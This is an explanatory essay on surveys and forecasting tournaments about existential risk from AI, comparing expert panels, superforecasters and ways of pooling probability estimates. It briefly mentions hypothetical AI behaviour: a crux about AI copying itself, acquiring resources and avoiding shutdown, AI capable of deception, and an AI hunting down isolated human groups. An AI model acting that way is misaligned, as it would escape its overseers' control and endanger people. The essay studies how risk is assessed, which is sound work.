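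Grace's best evidence that activists did not produce the 5% figure is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But the survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, it is hard to see what expertise the 5% reflects.

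Groups with a special interest in the subject give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a Summit on Existential Security asked attendees, mostly leaders in AI safety and related fields, for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Respondents also disagreed about what they were forecasting. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of humans no longer existed.

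People attending a Harvard University event on AI existential risk gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, their median answer to a close variant of the AI Impacts question was in the 40–60% band. The survey's organisers attribute the gap partly to self-selection, and also to small changes in the question and two years of AI progress.

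People who think a risk is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it or spend an evening hearing about it, so the medians at the summit and at Harvard would have been high whether the true risk was large or small. The safety leaders may well know more than other researchers, but their median isn't evidence that they do.

### Two panels on the next five years

Two recent panels answered questions about concrete harm in the near future. Their results are very hard to compare, even though such questions should leave less room for interpretation.

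*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 participants from 37 countries through a database, referrals, professional networks and a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

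For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the panel gave 18 of the risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

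The other panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys several hundred specialists in computing, economics, industry and policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155).

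| | Delphi panel | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | September–November 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Harm | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Deadline | Late 2030 | 2031 |
| Assumption about safeguards | No new ones | None stated |
| Summary figure | Mean | Product of two medians |
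| Result | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | About 16% for any such event |

The Delphi panel seems far more pessimistic than LEAP. It put the most likely catastrophe at 21.5%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than that. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against that calculation, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the risks are likely to be correlated. But even 21.5% is higher than LEAP's 16%, although LEAP's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower.

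Some of the gap may arise because the product of two medians is generally not the median of the products. Suppose three experts give the event a 30%, 62% and 95% chance of happening by 2050, and respectively give a 25%, 60% and 10% chance that it happens by 2031 if it happens at all. The medians are 62% and 25%, as in LEAP, but the experts' probabilities for 2031 are 7.5%, 37% and 9.5%, with a median of 9.5%. The Delphi figures are means, and in the AI Impacts survey the mean was three times the median of the same answers.

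The format may also affect the estimates. A Delphi participant with no idea how bad a risk was might have spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, putting 20% on catastrophe. The assumption about safeguards certainly affects the estimates. When Saeri and colleagues asked the panel to assume "pragmatic" measures against AI risks, the highest probability fell to 12%, below LEAP's 16%.

The surveys differ in what they count as harm, as well as in their thresholds. The Delphi panel could count the worldwide collapse of democracy as a catastrophe even if nobody died, whereas LEAP's question counted only deaths and damage. LEAP also asked about an event, while the Delphi question covered harm over five years, which could build up gradually. For example, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Even assuming slow AI progress, LEAP's median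 forecasts of these losses for 2026 to 2030 total well over $100 billion. If AI caused most of that, a Delphi participant might count it as a catastrophe, even if no single attack came close to LEAP's threshold.

We can't tell from the published probabilities how much of the gap each of these differences explains. If two percentage points of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities were for mass deaths and the rest for political harm, the two panels could agree about everything they both forecast. If 20 points were for mass deaths, they would disagree badly. The Delphi participants gave one set of probabilities per risk for all kinds of harm together, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different people may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. Both surveys collected written reasons. For instance, LEAP's forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure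 or cyberattacks. But to reconcile the numbers, someone would have to ask each participant how their probability divides among the routes.

### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave also covered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts gave separate probabilities for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

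| Catastrophe by | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Two experts who agree about how dangerous each scenario is could therefore still give very different overall probabilities if they expect different rates of progress. Another source of disagreement in the forecasters' written reasons was whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

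To calculate a single overall probability, one needs to know how likely each scenario is. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes a question about similar scenarios from an earlier LEAP wave. The experts were asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the progress made by then. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported their answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

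A forecast of how a panel will vote is different from a probability. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but so would one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the first is certain that most panellists will reject the rapid scenario. After this criticism, which titotal set out in more detail, the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Another objection in the original post was that even the slowest scenario assumed a great deal of progress, so a panellist who expected less had no accurate option. The institute replied that "best matching" covers that case. This is reasonable, but it means a vote for "slow" could stand for almost no progress.

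### Are the sceptics uninformed?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether one side of this wide disagreement had missed something. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) responded. They rated how well they knew various ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning.

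One of these was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It is a central step in many arguments that AI could be dangerous. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

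Field takes this as a sign that the basic concepts need better explanation. If that is right, many sceptics are rejecting an argument they have never encountered, and their low estimates deserve little weight. But people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it and learn its vocabulary, so the pattern doesn't show that learning the concepts would change sceptics' minds. Similarly, astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but learning those terms probably wouldn't persuade astronomers that astrology is true.

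The sample makes the second reading more plausible. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was affiliated with. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest, so they probably account for some of the correlation. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that worry comes from ignorance. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave risk estimates that were similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who hadn't. Both readings are probably true of some people, and a correlation can't show how many. It would be more useful to know whether a particular sceptic has heard the argument and what they think is wrong with it.

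### What a median is evidence of

A survey median is good evidence of how a group of people will answer a particular question, which can be worth knowing. Grace points out that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The 2023 survey refutes that claim, since 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Repeating a question can also show whether opinion is changing. But the median conceals how divided people are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

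The median is much weaker evidence about the risk itself. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Their median for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%. Perhaps they think the date makes no difference to the danger. It seems likelier that many people say 5% when they mean that something is improbable but they wouldn't rule it out, and that the news about AI did not change that. (The figure isn't quite universal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, cite a 2019 survey of similar researchers in which the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%.)

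As with a single expert, a listener should ask how much more likely the answer would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a 5% median is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Someone who began at 1% should then move to about 2%, not to 5%. If researchers would say 5% in either world, the listener should not move, and surveying ten times as many of them would make the median more precise without making it evidence of danger. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and thinks it is often better to urgently analyze the problems they point to than to act on the exact numbers.

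## Why did AI experts and superforecasters disagree, and who has been more accurate?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. The tournament is probably still the best comparison of the two groups, because both answered the same questions and had months to hear each other's arguments.

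### How the tournament worked

The economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words.

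The organisers had spent about six months on definitions. A "catastrophe" meant that at least 10% of the world's population died within five years. "Extinction" also included the population falling below 5,000.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and early indicators are hard to find. For the long-run questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave their own probability and was rewarded for predicting what the experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers also paid extra for written explanations that persuaded others.

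Suppose reciprocal scoring is used with two separate panels of good forecasters, so that each member of panel A earns more the closer their number is to panel B's median. If the evidence supports 3%, a member of A who works that out can expect careful people in B to do the same, so their best answer is 3%. In a randomized experiment on questions with known outcomes, forecasts made under this rule were about as accurate as those made under the Brier score.

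But the scoring rule rewards forecasters just as much if they all say 5% because they have all read that figure. On most short-run questions, both panels can use facts to make their forecasts more accurate. On extinction, they have little to coordinate on except earlier estimates. The tournament's own briefing on AI risk listed seven of these, and four were exactly 5%.

The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of every kind of disaster, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. This could mean that the low estimates are better, but it would also happen if people assumed that others thought as they did. Someone who put the risk of AI extinction at 1% would then predict 1% for everybody and be close to both groups' medians, while someone at 30% would be far off, whatever the true risk. The superforecasters'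 higher scores also came from knowing what other superforecasters would say, as they were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

### What the two groups forecast

These are the median probabilities for 2100. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
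| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | about 2% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural events, such as asteroid impacts, cause human extinction | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts' estimate of AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for nuclear war was about seven times as high. The two groups did not differ on natural events. Karger thinks this rules out the idea that experts are just worse at handling small probabilities and overstate everything. That seems only partly right, because anyone can look up how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and a published rate would correct a person who tends to overstate small risks. The pattern is still consistent with experts overstating small risks that have no published rate.

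People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general sense of how fragile the world is would explain this better than knowledge of AI would, and neither superforecasters nor experts have had feedback on whether that sense is accurate.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and extinction risk is a leading concern in that movement. This may have raised the experts' median, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the much larger AI Impacts survey chose people by their publications and got a median of 5% for a somewhat broader outcome.

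### Why months of argument changed so little

Hardly anyone, including the most active participants, changed their forecasts much, partly for mundane reasons. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast, waiting over a week for a reply, and arguing with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth, and doubted that comment threads were adequate for that. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. A superforecaster who took AI risk seriously found that many colleagues regarded recent progress as the usual hype, and could not get them to look closely enough to see why it might be different.

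Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). One commenter suggested that spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world would appeal more to superforecasters than to busy academics. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, which could itself lead to high risk estimates.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have kept disagreeing because they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions where no result would ever arrive to embarrass them. If they had been weighing the evidence methodically, four months of discussion should have brought them closer. In support, Karger and colleagues point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long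 run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

The second observation is decent evidence of bias. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who honestly believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability would also forecast a fairly ordinary 2024 and a terrible 2100. The explanation also applies to superforecasters, since one who says 0.38% is equally safe from embarrassment.

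### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and AI as the only subject. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The concerned group was referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The two groups read, wrote and talked on video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

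Sceptics and concerned participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The Forecasting Research Institute then considered four hypotheses about why the two groups still disagreed.

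The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because they failed to engage with each other's arguments. The participants worked hard and could summarise one another's views well. Karger adds that he sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 did not. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's summary left out its first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics may therefore have missed an important part of the argument.

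**Did they expect different things by 2030?** The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. It would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

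Such a crux may still close little of the gap. Nobody can expect their own probability to rise on average, so the two sides can expect to converge only if they disagree about how the crux will turn out. In an invented example to set beside the sceptics' figures, the concerned group gives the finding a 40% chance and would move from 25% to 34% if it occurred and to 19% if it did not.

- If the sceptics' 1% is right, the concerned group will end up at 0.01 × 34% + 0.99 × 19% ≈ 19% on average, and the gap closes by about six percentage points.
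- If the concerned group's 40% is right, the sceptics will end up at 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.09% ≈ 0.45% on average, and the gap closes by about a third of a point.

The real result was worse than this example, since one of the best cruxes would close the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. The two sides also mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would appear or an AI would actually seek power in a harmful way. The near-term economic effects of AI, which take up much of the public argument, were not a strong crux for either group.

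Whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk was a highly informative crux for both groups. So even participants who had spent weeks on the arguments treated other people's conclusions as evidence.

The institute found substantial evidence that the two groups had different long-run expectations, but also some surprising agreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

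The institute and Karger present this largely as a disagreement about timing. The sceptics expected that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. But the thousand-year question covered a different outcome as well as a longer period. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe by then. So either they thought this century much safer than later ones, or they put most of the 30% on outcomes short of existential catastrophe, but the two medians don't show which.

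The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

### Who has to make the long argument?

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One asked whether the concerned participants also trusted multi-step arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only on AI, that would look like special pleading.

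Another view is that the concerned group relied more on theory because of the position it had to defend, not because it was especially fond of theory. Nobody has ever built an AI far beyond human ability, and no technology has ever killed everyone, so a sceptic can simply point to history. Anyone who expects a break with history has to explain, step by step, why it would happen.

A third commenter accepted that explanation but denied that it helped, because long arguments about how the future will go are usually wrong, even when no shorter one is available. In this commenter's view, if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. The commenter added that people in AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster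 who raised an estimate from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on which outcome one treats as normal. The sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of events, each of which might not happen, while the other group thought the same of survival. In the concerned group's view, once AI is much more capable than people, somebody has to get its aims right, keep them right and stop everyone else from getting them wrong. A rule of distrusting long chains therefore can't favour either side until they agree which outcome requires one. History supports the sceptics' starting point, although both groups agreed that past frequencies are harder to use for unprecedented events.

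### Who has been more accurate so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute graded the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

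The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
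| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four results are far from independent, because all of them reflect language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the results amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by something like 2 or 4 to 1. The experts were also wrong, though less so than the superforecasters. They thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 was very unlikely, and it happened in July of that year.

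The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps people who work on a technology generally expect more from it, in which case the experts' success on AI benchmarks is partly due to a general optimism that was correct for AI.

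Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Their success also shows that a good score can mean little here, because an assumption of no change would score very well on human extinction every year until extinction happened. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

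The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. With 38 questions, many of them easy, luck had a large effect on accuracy scores, which would hide a weak connection. But the results don't support the claim that better forecasters were either more or less worried.

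A survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress during 2025 had a similar result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reports that three quarters gave a chance of roughly 10% or more that machines better than people at every task would lead to something extremely bad. Half expected such machines by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected the machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so even a year of dramatic AI progress did not show which group was right.

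### Superforecasters have since revised further

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and the experts expected it in 2046. More recent forecasts from both groups come from the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares these forecasts with those the same people gave nine months earlier.

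In one question, experts and superforecasters predicted the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them shrank by about half. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

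On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters expected AI to succeed 80% of the time by 2028 on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030.

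The shift from 2060 to 2047 doesn't measure how much forecasters changed their minds, because the questions differ from those of 2022 and the people are not entirely the same. Still, superforecasters seem to have been willing to revise their forecasts in response to benchmark results, after months of argument had hardly changed their views. This fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that demonstrations would persuade them but theory would not.

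Despite their faster timelines, about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

### How much errors about capabilities reveal about extinction

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate combines the probability that very capable AI arrives in time with the probability that it then causes the disaster. Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but that error bears mainly on the first probability, so it is only limited evidence that 0.38% is too low.

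In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups gave nearly the same probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of domains by 2100: 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. If all the risk comes from such AI, the sceptics' estimates imply a 0.12%/0.90 ≈ 0.13% chance of existential catastrophe once it exists, and the concerned group's imply 20%/0.88 ≈ 23%. Dividing one median by another is rough, but these results differ by a factor of about 170. A sceptic who became certain that this AI would arrive by 2100 would raise their overall risk estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

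Speed matters more than that calculation implies, because AI that arrives in 2035 has much longer to cause a disaster before 2100 than AI that arrives in 2090, and people have less time to prepare. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts judged an AI catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Multiplying the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% by five would give 1.9%, more than halfway to the AI experts' 3%, while the same adjustment would raise the collaboration sceptics' 0.12% to only 0.6%, far below 20%. An error about the pace of AI could therefore explain much of the disagreement in the tournament but very little of the disagreement in the collaboration.

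A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster then gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 6%. The same respondents' earlier medians for extinction caused by AI were 0.225% and 2%, but some of the apparent increase may come from the wording, because the new question covered extinction from any cause. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts had also given 1% and 6% for extinction from all causes. The two groups still differed by a factor of six when asked to assume the same AI.

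The remaining disagreements are about things that a mathematics benchmark doesn't test. The institute's list includes how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptical teams in the tournament had argued, for instance, that an AI would need to hunt down isolated groups in deserts and jungles who posed no threat to it. An Olympiad gold medal gives no reason to think they were wrong, and the AI experts had no special training in that question.

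The errors do weaken one of the sceptics' premises, though. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, but the field where disagreement was greatest changed faster than they thought at all likely. Someone who trusted the 0.38% estimate because that assumption generally works should now trust it less, even without knowing what number should replace it.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by nine to one on the timing of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust the forecasts for 2100 of whichever group proves right about 2030.

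## Can unexplained numbers be combined into a better one?

In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's own. This suggests that we can learn something from unexplained numbers by combining many of them, so that one person's mistake matters less. This works less well when people make the same mistakes.

Suppose 100 people estimate the length of a bridge. Each is typically off by 10 metres, some too high and some too low, for unrelated reasons. Averaging their estimates cancels most of the errors. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so here it is about 1 metre. But if all 100 used a map that shows the bridge 5 metres too long, their average will also be about 5 metres too long, and adding more people who use the same map won't correct it.

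*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) uses the identity that the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their spread (the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean). In one of its examples, three models predict US economic growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The mean is 1.33% and the spread is 3.39. If growth turns out to be 1%, the models' squared errors average 3.5, and the mean's squared error is only 0.11. If growth turns out to be 5%, all three predictions were too low. Their squared errors average 16.83 and the mean's is 13.44, so averaging removes only a fifth of the squared error.

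The spread can't be negative, so on this measure an average is never worse than picking one of the estimates at random. It can still be much worse than the best estimate, and averaging doesn't help when everyone gives the same wrong number. Averaging is probably poorly suited to estimates of extinction risk from AI, because many of the people who give them have read the same arguments and one another's numbers.

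### Three ways to average 0.12% and 20%

After eight weeks of discussion in 2023, the sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Someone could combine these medians into a single number in several ways.

The median is the middle value once the estimates are in order, or halfway between the middle two if their number is even. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by the number of estimates. With two estimates the median and mean are the same, and for 0.12% and 20% they are about 10%. To find the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n estimates, and converts the result back to a probability. The odds are about 1 to 832 for 0.12% and 1 to 4 for 20%. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, so the pooled odds are 1 to 58, or 1.7%.

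The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher estimate here, while the geometric mean is sensitive to both. If the sceptics had said 0.012%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.5%. If the concerned group had said 40%, the arithmetic mean would double to 20%, and the geometric mean would rise only to 2.8%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example that favors the geometric mean. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives that bed 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 49.98%, while the geometric mean gives it 94.6%. Each expert's very low number came from looking under a bed, and the arithmetic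 mean loses most of that information.

The arithmetic mean is right when only one of the estimates applies and the listener doesn't know which. For example, a workshop has two identical-looking pumps with no labels, one that fails on 20% of starts and one that fails on 0.12%. Anyone who picks a pump at random faces a 10% chance of failure, and someone who planned for 1.7% would greatly underestimate the risk. A listener who thinks that one camp understands AI risk and the other doesn't, but can't tell which, is in the same position. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the arithmetic mean to a listener who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. That gives 5.5%, compared with 3.2% for the geometric mean.

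The listener needn't trust both camps equally. Someone who is 90% sure that the sceptics are right should estimate 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. So even a small chance that the worried people are right keeps the answer far above 0.12%. The same effect makes the arithmetic mean easy to distort. If one member of a panel of 100 says 100%, the mean is at least 1%, however bad that person's reasons are. The geometric mean can be distorted in the other direction, because a single 0% makes it zero unless someone else says 100%. The median resists single extreme answers, but it is zero if 51 people say 0% and 49 say 50%.

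No rule for combining estimates has every desirable property. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance before 2050 and a 9% chance afterwards, and another gives 9% and 1%. Both give 10% in total. The arithmetic mean is 5% for each period, or 10% in total. The geometric mean of odds is about 3.1% for each period, or about 6.1% in total, but it is 10% when applied directly to the experts' totals.

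The geometric mean has an advantage when new evidence doubles everyone's odds. Pooling 0.12% and 20% and then doubling the odds gives the same result as doubling first and then pooling. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 18.3% and pooling last gives 16.8%. Neyman cites proofs that no rule can have this property while also keeping unanimous answers unchanged and making the pooled probability of an event depend only on what people said about that event.

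### The same numbers can need different answers

Two experts start from a probability of 1/2. Each sees some evidence and now says 2/3. Any average of their estimates is 2/3, but their evidence may support a different number.

In one of Neyman's examples, two experts forecast whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. Its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. An expert who has seen one trial flip land heads should forecast 2/3. If both experts saw the same flip, the combined forecast should still be 2/3. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, it should be 3/4.

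*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example in which the correct combined forecast is higher than either expert's own. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two experts forecast whether it is the two-headed one. Heads is twice as likely with that coin, so an expert who sees one flip land heads moves from even odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. If the other expert sees a separate flip land heads, that expert also forecasts 2/3, but the two flips together double the odds again to 4 to 1, or 4/5.

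Doubling twice is correct here because the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome. Once you know which coin it is, one flip gives no information about the other. In Neyman's example, the flips are still correlated even if you know tomorrow's result, because both depend on the coin's unknown bias. The second head therefore partly repeats the evidence from the first.

An average can also leave out everything the experts know. In a standard example, each of two experts sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ (the XOR function). Neither bit alone helps predict the event, so both experts estimate 1/2 and the average is 1/2, even though the two bits together determine whether the event happens.

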